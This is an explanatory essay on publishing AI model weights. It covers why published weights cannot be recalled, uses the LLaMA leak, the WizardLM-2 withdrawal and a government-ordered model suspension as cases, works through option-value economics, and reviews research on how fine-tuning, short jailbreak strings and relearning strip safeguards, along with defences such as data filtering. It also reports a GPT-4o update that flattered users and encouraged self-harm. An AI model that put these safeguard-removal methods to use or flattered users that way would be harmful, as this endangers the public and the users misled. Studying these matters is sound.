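# Why publishing AI model weights cannot be undone, and which limits survive it

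## What publishing a model's weights means

When someone uses a closed AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, their request goes over the internet to servers that the developer runs or rents. The model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Users can download an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run it themselves. The files are on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models, and the *GLM-5.3* page there gives the instructions. One command installs a program called vLLM, and a second starts the model. Requests then go to whatever machine the user has chosen, without involving Z.ai.

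Some models are offered both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Amazon released one, called Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Customers can pay to use it through Amazon's cloud service, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that they can also download it and run it on their own hardware. The model is the same in both cases, but the two options differ in who can see and refuse requests.

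### Weights, fine-tuning and the harness

Most of what the user downloads is weights. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. During training, an algorithm runs through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights store what the model has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped produce. Copying the system's weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

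Running a model means loading its weights into memory and passing a request through them. The biggest models need powerful hardware for this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing each weight to half a byte still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single machine with a consumer graphics card can handle, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Anyone can download these models, but not everyone can run them at home. However, a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent the machines, and smaller models need much less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the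 best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples, to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Bengio and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model. Further training on a larger scale can change a model a good deal. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model for three more weeks after a public preview, before publishing the weights. Mistral says this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. Few outsiders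 could match Mistral's resources, but further training requires nothing from the developer except the weights.

A model on its own turns input into output and then stops. Making it an agent requires an agent harness (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding), which is software that passes the model's output to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and feeds the results back in. The harness also sets which permissions the agent has, how long it may run, and when it must wait for a person's approval. It is separate from the weights, and whoever runs the model chooses it. Many safety measures are also separate from the weights. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built from several models, a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter that blocks harmful requests is part of this kind of system, so someone who downloads only the weights gets the model without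 the filter or the other components.

### What a developer can do after launch

A company that keeps its model's weights private can keep controlling the model for as long as it offers the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why each of the usual measures fails or weakens badly once the weights are published.

| Control | With a closed model | Does it end at publication? |
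|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The developer can ask who a customer is before granting access | Yes. Anyone with a copy can use it or pass it on |
| Monitoring | The developer can watch requests for signs of misuse | Yes. Requests to a private copy never reach the developer |
| Filters | Software blocks harmful inputs and outputs | In effect. The developer can supply filters, and the user can switch them off |
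| Bans | The developer can close an account that breaks the rules | Yes. A private copy needs no account |
| Patches | The developer changes the model for every user at once | Mostly. The developer can publish a better version, and users can ignore it |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops the service or goes back to an older version | Yes, for copies that people already hold |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model that then powered much of ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they had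 already downloaded.

Attackers still get around the safeguards on closed models at a high rate, although developers have made this harder, according to Bengio and colleagues. A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps these controls over its own hosted service. Amazon, for example, can still ban a customer from using Ergo in its cloud, but it cannot apply these controls to a customer who has already downloaded the files.

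### What a rule can restrict

Discussions of "restricting AI" often conflate four kinds of restriction. A law or a company's own policy can restrict training, for example by capping the computing power used to train a new model. It can restrict the developer's internal use of an existing model, such as using it to write the company's code or help with its research. It can restrict deployment to others, which means offering the model to customers or the public. It can also restrict publication, which means making the weights available for download.

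Offering a model as a service and publishing its weights are easy to confuse, because companies call both a "release". In 2026 several developers did the two at different times. Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro as a service in late October and promised, in its launch post on its product site, Kimi, to publish the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face on 5 November. Mistral opened its preview of Large 4 on 6 October and scheduled the weights for the 27th, leaving about three weeks for tests with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

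Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned, and it wanted to harden the model first. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, a test of finding such holes, though KIberblick notes that it trailed both at turning a hole into a working attack. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, and until then it could still have decided never to publish them.

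Theft of the weights would have the same effect as publication, even though no one had decided to publish them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

Limits on autonomy concern what a running agent may do without a person, such as which accounts it can open, how much it can spend, and how many hours it can work before somebody checks on it. Amazon (2026) describes Ergo sorting a weekend's worth of customer support email from one prompt, with no human input. A rule could let Amazon train, use, sell and publish Ergo but require a person to approve each refund before the agent pays it. Conversely, a model that nobody outside the laboratory may use can run inside it for days with little supervision. These limits mostly take effect in the harness,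 so they depend on whoever set it up.

### Who publishes, and what users gain

The strong open-weight models of late 2026 come from fairly few companies: Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States. Their models are good enough to compete with some closed ones. On coding tasks that Amazon keeps private so they stay out of training data, Amazon's Ergo solved 65% and K3.1 Pro 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85%, but GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, solved only 55%. Because Amazon wrote the test and its own model came first among the open ones, Ergo's figure should be treated with some caution, though the general picture needs less. Mozilla estimates that open models usually trail closed ones by roughly four months.

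"Open" here means that anyone can download the weights, and often little more. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the phrase "open source" for such models because many developers withhold the training data or the full code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences also vary, and Z.ai and Mistral each wrote their own for their latest models.

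A hospital or a defence contractor can run an open model on its own machines without sending sensitive records to another company. Users can also adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes, or work that no large developer would bother with, such as supporting a minority language with little written material. Price matters a lot too. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the same index of ability, at 60% of the price. In its survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Projects built on open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling.

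Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it, alter it and test it in ways its developer did not plan for, which a closed service seldom allows. Casper and colleagues spend most of their paper on the dangers, but they credit the publication of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the best of its time.

Publishing the weights also makes a model permanently available to its users. A business that holds the weights can run the same model in ten years' time, whereas one that builds on a closed model has to accept the developer's decisions to change it, raise its price or retire it. The same permanence stops a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep the benefit without the danger. Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to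 do much damage, but the question is harder for stronger models.

### Slowing deployment instead of training

People who want AI to advance more slowly disagree about what to restrict. Limiting training is the obvious way to prevent harm, since a model that is never trained can't cause any, but it also gives up any good the model would have done and deprives safety researchers of the systems they most need to study. Some would therefore let developers keep training models but restrict who may use a new model, for which purposes, and how far it may act alone.

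There is a decent case for deploying models gradually. Many of the harms people fear, such as fraud, cyberattacks and sudden job losses, depend on large numbers of people having access to a model. Evidence about those harms also arrives late. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof leave the public exposed. Gradual deployment eases the dilemma somewhat, because a regulator can let a few users in, see what happens, and widen or narrow access accordingly. Mistral's three weeks of testing were a small, voluntary version of this. Gradual deployment doesn't by itself limit what a developer does with the model in-house, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

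The plan to slow deployment while leaving training alone also assumes that someone can refuse to allow particular uses of a model. For a closed model, the developer can do this, and a government knows which company to regulate. Once the weights are public, every holder of a copy with enough hardware decides separately how to deploy the model and what its agents may do. Even if the most cautious developers keep their own models closed, limits on those models become much less effective when a rival publishes the weights of a similarly capable one. Some people conclude that limits on deployment, use and autonomy become unenforceable as soon as strong weights are public. If they are right, anyone who hoped to slow deployment without restricting training must either prevent publication or return to restricting training.

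## What cannot be undone after publication

The argument that limits on AI become unenforceable rests on the premise that publication is irreversible. Here, "irreversible" means only that a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, because a recall succeeds only when every existing copy is out of use. The developer can still end its own service at any time, so that its servers stop answering requests, and delete its download page, so that newcomers no longer find the files there.

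Published weights can't be recalled, mostly for reasons that apply to any digital file. Copying a file takes almost no effort and leaves the original intact. Nobody keeps a register of the copies. Hugging Face counts downloads, but the count doesn't show which files people later moved to private servers or passed to friends. Anyone who still has one copy can make any number of new ones. By contrast, a carmaker recalling faulty brakes can write to the registered owners, and the number of faulty cars doesn't grow if some owners never bring theirs in.

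The missing register also means that nobody could confirm a successful recall. Suppose a developer deletes its page after ten minutes, finds four downloads in the log and persuades all four people to erase their files. The model may be gone, but the developer and any government relying on the recall would have only those four people's word for it.

Bengio and colleagues say that published weights cannot be rolled back wholesale, but they judge that removing them from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. People with stronger motives can look for a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Two episodes illustrate how quickly such copies appear.

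### Two attempts to take weights back

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA language model to researchers whom it approved case by case. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that soon afterwards somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The files spread by torrent, a method in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

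A programmer, shawwn, then made the download even easier by publishing *llama-dl*, a GitHub repository with a script that fetched all four sizes of the model, the largest with 65 billion weights, in 19 minutes and 21 seconds. Meta closed the route that the script relied on. shawwn noted this at 2:43 one morning and began copying the weights to a commercial storage service. At 3:58, an hour and a quarter later, shawwn reported having copied everything and pointed the script at the new location.

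On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about the repository. The complaint, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), named one address but said that most of the copies other users had made were also infringing, so GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, all on its own site. The script fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing it took away a convenient way to get the files but did not affect the torrents. A copy of llama-dl, including the notes from that night, also survived on an independent code-hosting site.

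Meta had never meant to make LLaMA public. A year later, in April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2 too soon, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for harmful or abusive output, and explained that it hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. According to reporting by The Information that Slashdot relayed, Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. That was the right stage for the control, but the team bypassed it by mistake.

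By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also put WizardLM-2 online almost as soon as it appeared. It named the service "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep updating it with the best fine-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x22B, a Mistral model, so anyone searching for WizardLM-2 by name could easily have missed that copy. OctoAI then ran its own toxicity tests and published the results. Another hosting company, DeepInfra, went on listing the smaller version of the model long after the withdrawal. Its page *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024), which shows Microsoft's logo, also carries a banner for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a much later model.

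These episodes are evidence about copying, but they provide little evidence about harm, since both models were weak by the standards of late 2026 and Microsoft had skipped a test, not found a danger. They also made the news because people wanted the models. An obscure model may well vanish when its page does because nobody kept a copy. That does little to help a regulator, because the models it would most want to recall are the ones people have most reason to save.

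### Switching off a closed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rolled back a faulty GPT-4o update. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly removed much of the bad behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

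When OpenAI stopped the model from flattering people on Tuesday, it could not undo the effects of advice that someone had already taken on Saturday. Ending a service limits only future harm, so it helps more the earlier someone notices the fault.

OpenAI's own checks had missed the fault. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Similar checks could just as easily miss a fault in a model before its weights are published. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b that August, it gave up the ability to fix such a fault for everyone.

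In June 2026 the US government made use of the same off switch. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either version, inside or outside the United States, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts. (Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export is a separate legal question.)

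According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everybody. It described this as withdrawing a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

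According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique that had alarmed the government. It says the filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Within 19 days, Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide, restored it to selected users, patched it and put it back on sale. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which OpenAI could do only because it still held the weights.

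Anthropic also had to restore access through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the shutdown had worked across several hosts. Anthropic knew which companies were offering its model and had agreements with them, whereas Microsoft had no such list for WizardLM-2. Published weights are therefore irrecoverable because the publisher does not know who holds them, not because of the number of copies as such.

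It is less clear whether the directive made anyone safer. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government removed one source of this ability and left many others. The episode is good evidence that a developer can turn off a closed model quickly, but it does little to show that this helps when similar models remain available.

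### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Economists have a method for working out how much caution an irreversible choice deserves. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed it for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. An owner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing cannot be undone. If the owner will know more next year about what the forest is worth, clearing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge.

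Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain and waiting would provide new information.

In an invented example, a developer has a finished model and two periods to plan for. If it publishes the weights now, the model brings a benefit of 10 in each period. With probability p, the model turns out to be dangerous and also causes harm of 100 in the second period. Publishing now is therefore worth 20 − 100p on average.

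The developer could instead offer the model as a closed service first. That brings only 8 in the first period, because some users need the weights. By the end of the period, the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the developer publishes it and gets another 10. If it is dangerous, the developer withdraws it and gets nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth 8 + 10(1 − p), or 18 − 10p.

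Publishing at once has a higher expected value than waiting if 20 − 100p is greater than 18 − 10p, where p is the chance of danger. This is true when p is below 2/90, or about 2.2%. At a 1% chance of danger, the expected value is 19 for publishing at once and 17.9 for waiting, while at 5% it is 15 for publishing at once and 17.5 for waiting.

Suppose that p is 5% but the developer learns nothing during the closed period. It would then publish in the second period anyway, for an average gain of 10 − 5 = 5. Adding the 8 from the first period gives 13, which is worse than publishing at once. With learning, the second period is worth 9.5 instead of 5. The difference of 4.5 is the quasi-option value, and here it is large enough to make waiting better than publishing at once.

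Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this value as E[max] − max[E], where E means the average over what might happen. This is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. Fisher shows that it is never negative. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and the example above uses plain averages throughout. Fisher nevertheless admits to being among the generations of cost-benefit analysts who left learning out of their calculations.

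If the developer could recall published weights at the end of the first period, publishing would be worth 10 + 10(1 − p), or 20 − 10p, which is 2 more than waiting for any value of p. In this example, the only reason to wait is that published weights cannot be recalled.

Publishing at once is better if p is below the threshold (B − C) / (H − B), where B is the benefit per period from published weights, C is the benefit of the closed service in the first period, and H is the harm. The numerator is the benefit lost by waiting, and the denominator is the net harm avoided by withdrawing a dangerous model in time. The table changes one input at a time.

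| Change to the example | Publishing at once wins if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Harm of 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.2% |
| Harm of 40 | 6.7% |
| Closed service worth 5 in the first period instead of 8 | 5.6% |
| Closed service worth 9.5 | 0.6% |
| Closed period reveals half of all dangers | 4.4% |
| Closed period reveals a tenth of all dangers | 22% |

The last two rows assume that the developer publishes any model in which it has found no danger. At 22%, both choices are worth about −2, so a developer that could keep the model closed permanently should do that instead.

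Nobody knows p or H for a real model, and whether a given release adds any risk beyond that of existing models is a separate question. The calculation is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Two people who agree about everything except whether the harm would be 40 or 1,000 will set thresholds that differ by a factor of more than thirty. Arguing about the benefits of open models would not bring them closer.

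How much a developer can learn during a closed period also matters. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. For AI models this is only partly true. The fault in GPT-4o and the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards both came to light within about three days of launch, which is encouraging for short trials such as Mistral's three-week preview of Large 4. But a closed service only shows a developer what people do with the model while its safeguards are in place, not what they would do with a copy they could fine-tune. The developer should attack its own copy before publishing, but it is unlikely to think of everything that thousands of strangers will try.

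### Does permanence matter in practice?

One reply is that models go out of date. The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back as a different sort of forest. Something similar happens to published weights when people move on to better models, and few would choose the first LLaMA for serious work today. If an attacker's success depends on having better tools than the defender, an old model becomes less dangerous as defenders get newer ones and repair the security holes it can find. In the example, this lowers the harm H, and once H is below 12, publishing at once is the better choice whatever p is.

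The argument that released models become obsolete seems fairly good for some cyberattacks, at least where defenders keep up. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model's help with making a pathogen still works after a more capable model comes out. Hardware also gets cheaper, so a model that needs a rack of rented machines today will be within reach of more people in a few years, and the number who could misuse it may rise before interest in it fades. Obsolescence also does not undo the damage from a serious attack in the first six months.

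Permanence also benefits users. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to a model for 19 days because of a finding the company considered narrow and minor. A hospital running published weights on its own machines could have kept using them. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build leading models, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones.

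Suppose permanence is worth an extra 3 in every period in which the weights are public. B then rises from 10 to 13, and the threshold rises from 2.2% to about 5.7%. But a developer that waits and finds its model safe goes on to publish it, so users get the same permanence one period later. The objection is therefore a strong argument against never publishing but a weaker one against a short delay, unless the users who most need the weights would commit to something else in the meantime.

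The comparison has so far assumed that nobody steals the closed weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful. Weights can also leak without a break-in, as LLaMA's did after Meta gave the files to outsiders it had individually approved. A closed trial therefore keeps the choice open only if users send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

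The risk of theft weakens the case for waiting by less than one might expect. If stolen weights do as much harm as published ones, a 10% chance of theft during the closed period makes waiting worth 18 − 20p and raises the threshold from 2.2% to 2.5%. A 50% chance raises it to 5%, and the case for waiting disappears only when theft is almost 90% likely. These figures may overstate the effect, because a thief who wants an advantage over others has good reason not to share the weights. If the thief posts them, the developer is no better able to recall them than Meta was in 2023.

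## Whether safeguards survive once anyone can change the model

A developer cannot recall published weights, but it can choose what goes into them before release. If a model refused to help with a biological weapon, and kept refusing no matter how people modified it, the copies in other people's hands would be much less worrying. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and some have tried to make the refusals last. Whether they succeed depends on tamper resistance, which is the amount of data, computing power and skill that someone with the weights needs to undo a safeguard.

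Filters and monitors run outside the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. Casper and colleagues still think releasing filters alongside the weights is worthwhile, and an honest business may well want them. But a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights themselves.

### Refusals and the knowledge underneath

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Later training, called fine-tuning, shapes how it answers. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and it is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making nerve gas, the model learns to refuse but keeps the chemistry it picked up in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and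 colleagues that compares the usual effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. A little more fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid much of the safety training in some models. These included a small version of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's own service. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests and lost little general ability. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples that customers submitted, but Meta had no such control over weights that people had already downloaded.

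FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, later measured how much dangerous capability a model's refusals hold back. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) multiplied each model's accuracy (the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology it gets right) by its compliance (the share of dangerous requests it answers instead of refusing). They called the product "effective dangerous capabilities", and the safety gap is the difference in this product before and after somebody removes the refusals.

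The team tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and used 51 examples to remove the refusals. Larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly, and compliance rose steeply once the refusals were gone, so removing them added more dangerous capability in larger models. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model gets 40% of the questions right and a large one 80%, and that both comply with 5% of dangerous requests before the change and 95% after it. The share of dangerous requests answered correctly then rises from 2% to 38% for the small model and from 4% to 76% for the large one. The refusals in this example work equally well in both models and are equally easy to remove, so the large model's bigger increase comes entirely from its greater accuracy.

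The measure is crude. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score 25% by guessing, which makes small models look more dangerous than they are. Answering a quiz question correctly is also much easier than making a weapon. On the other hand, the team tried only two ways of removing refusals, and a determined attacker might do better.

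Refusals have not become much sturdier since then, at least in Moonshot's models. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published joint American and British tests of Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to hack, though it was well behind the best closed models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

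*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the same short piece of text was used with every request, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them. FAR.AI published these results on 9 November, days after the weights came out. The method required no fine-tuning, so the hardware requirements for retraining such a large model offered no protection.

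Hardware does matter for attacks that need retraining. Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of this kind mostly from well-resourced groups. They also warn that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its radiology reports could weaken them without noticing, unless it repeats the safety tests afterwards.

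### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers accept that plain refusals are weak but argue that developers can build sturdier limits into a model before publishing it. One method is unlearning, further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. Another is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer attacks its own model and adjusts the weights until the attacks work less well. Both would suit developers because neither requires repeating pretraining, by far the most expensive stage.

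The results so far are poor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Methods that suppress a concept inside the model, such as violence, resist some misuse, but people with the skill to fine-tune can often reverse these too. O'Brien and colleagues put the limit for existing tamper-resistant methods at several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, and an attacker can use the same examples for many steps, so the two figures are compatible.)

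Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, offer an explanation. Unlearning lowers the chance that the model gives a forbidden answer today, but an attacker cares about how fast the model would learn that answer tomorrow. When someone fine-tunes a model, the training program works out a gradient, which is a direction in which to move the weights so that the training examples become more likely. Call the attacker's gradient g, and call the part of it that affects the forbidden subject Πg. The paper proves that one small step of size η raises the model's score on the subject by at most about

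η × L × ‖Πg‖,

where ‖Πg‖ is the length of that part and L limits how quickly the score can change as the weights move. Unlearning makes the starting score small, but it doesn't make ‖Πg‖ small. Two models can therefore give exactly the same answers on the day of publication and still differ a good deal in how much they gain from the attacker's first step.

Their experiment used a model with 2 billion weights and facts about 20 authors whom the model had never encountered. For each author, the defender trained the model against four facts, and the attacker trained it on eight different ones. The team then scored how much of the attacker's text they could draw out of the model. With one well-known unlearning method, the score rose from 0.112 before the attack to 0.326 after it, and with another, from 0.032 to 0.257. The second method looked much better at release, but it did no more to slow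 the attacker. Its score rose by 0.225, compared with 0.214 for the first.

The same paper proposes a remedy. Before publication, the developer trains a throwaway copy of the model on samples of the forbidden material, notes which internal units change most, and pushes those units in the real model into a range where training barely changes them. In tests on several families of models, this resisted relearning better than ordinary unlearning did. The idea is promising but early, and its theory covers only a single training step, while a real attacker takes many. In a preliminary test, the team completely blocked learning in the 10% of units it expected to matter most, but this cut the attacker's gain by only 24%, so plenty of learning still happened in the other units.

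There is also good reason to distrust such results, including the encouraging ones. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the ten-example study in 2023, later examined defences whose inventors had called them durable. The resulting paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), shows through several case studies that even testing these defences is very hard, and that the tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method, TAR, out of their comparison, partly because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

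Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to a precisely described attacker. For example, a developer might say that its safeguard held against an attacker with a thousand examples and one day on a single machine. A regulator could check that claim and decide whether the safeguard was enough, but would learn little from the term "tamper-resistant" alone.

### Leaving the knowledge out

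Since knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model, and for the others they removed most of the biology documents that might help someone make a pathogen.

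The filter had two stages. A program first passed any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage, which reduced the computing needed. A small AI model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then read the rest and judge whether the content was a concern. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the language model.

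The team also tried a blunter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document containing two listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase of training on higher-quality text. Many of these documents were probably harmless, but the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models did badly on questions about hazardous biology, and they substantially resisted the team's attempts to teach the subject back. This resistance lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences applied after training could withstand. Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as two thousand books contain, whereas 51 examples were enough to remove the refusals in Llama 3.

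This is the best evidence that a limit can outlast publication, but it has gaps. The test questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models were also weak, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the public version of the test, where guessing scores 25%, so there was not much knowledge to withhold. And although 300 million tokens is large for a fine-tuning attack, it is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. Someone willing to spend a few percent of the original training cost would be far outside the range of the experiment, and the resistance may not hold there.

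The defence also failed when the researchers simply put the missing information into the prompt. The filtered models could use it because they had learned to read and reason about biology in general and lacked only the particular facts. An agent harness with a search tool can fetch those facts without its user having to know where to look. Circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, helped against this attack and worked well combined with filtering. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

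Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simple tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests. It also doesn't seem to work for very narrow scientific topics. They also mention that an attempt at filtering proved ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to say why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how carefully. Documents in other languages may slip through, and larger models, which learn more from each example, may need stricter filters. A developer may also not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long and expensive training run.

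### Models with removable parts

Filtering also has a commercial drawback, because every user gets a model that lacks the filtered knowledge. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want virology that a developer would rather not give to the public. Anthropic notes that a developer using filters would have to train separate models for the two groups, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

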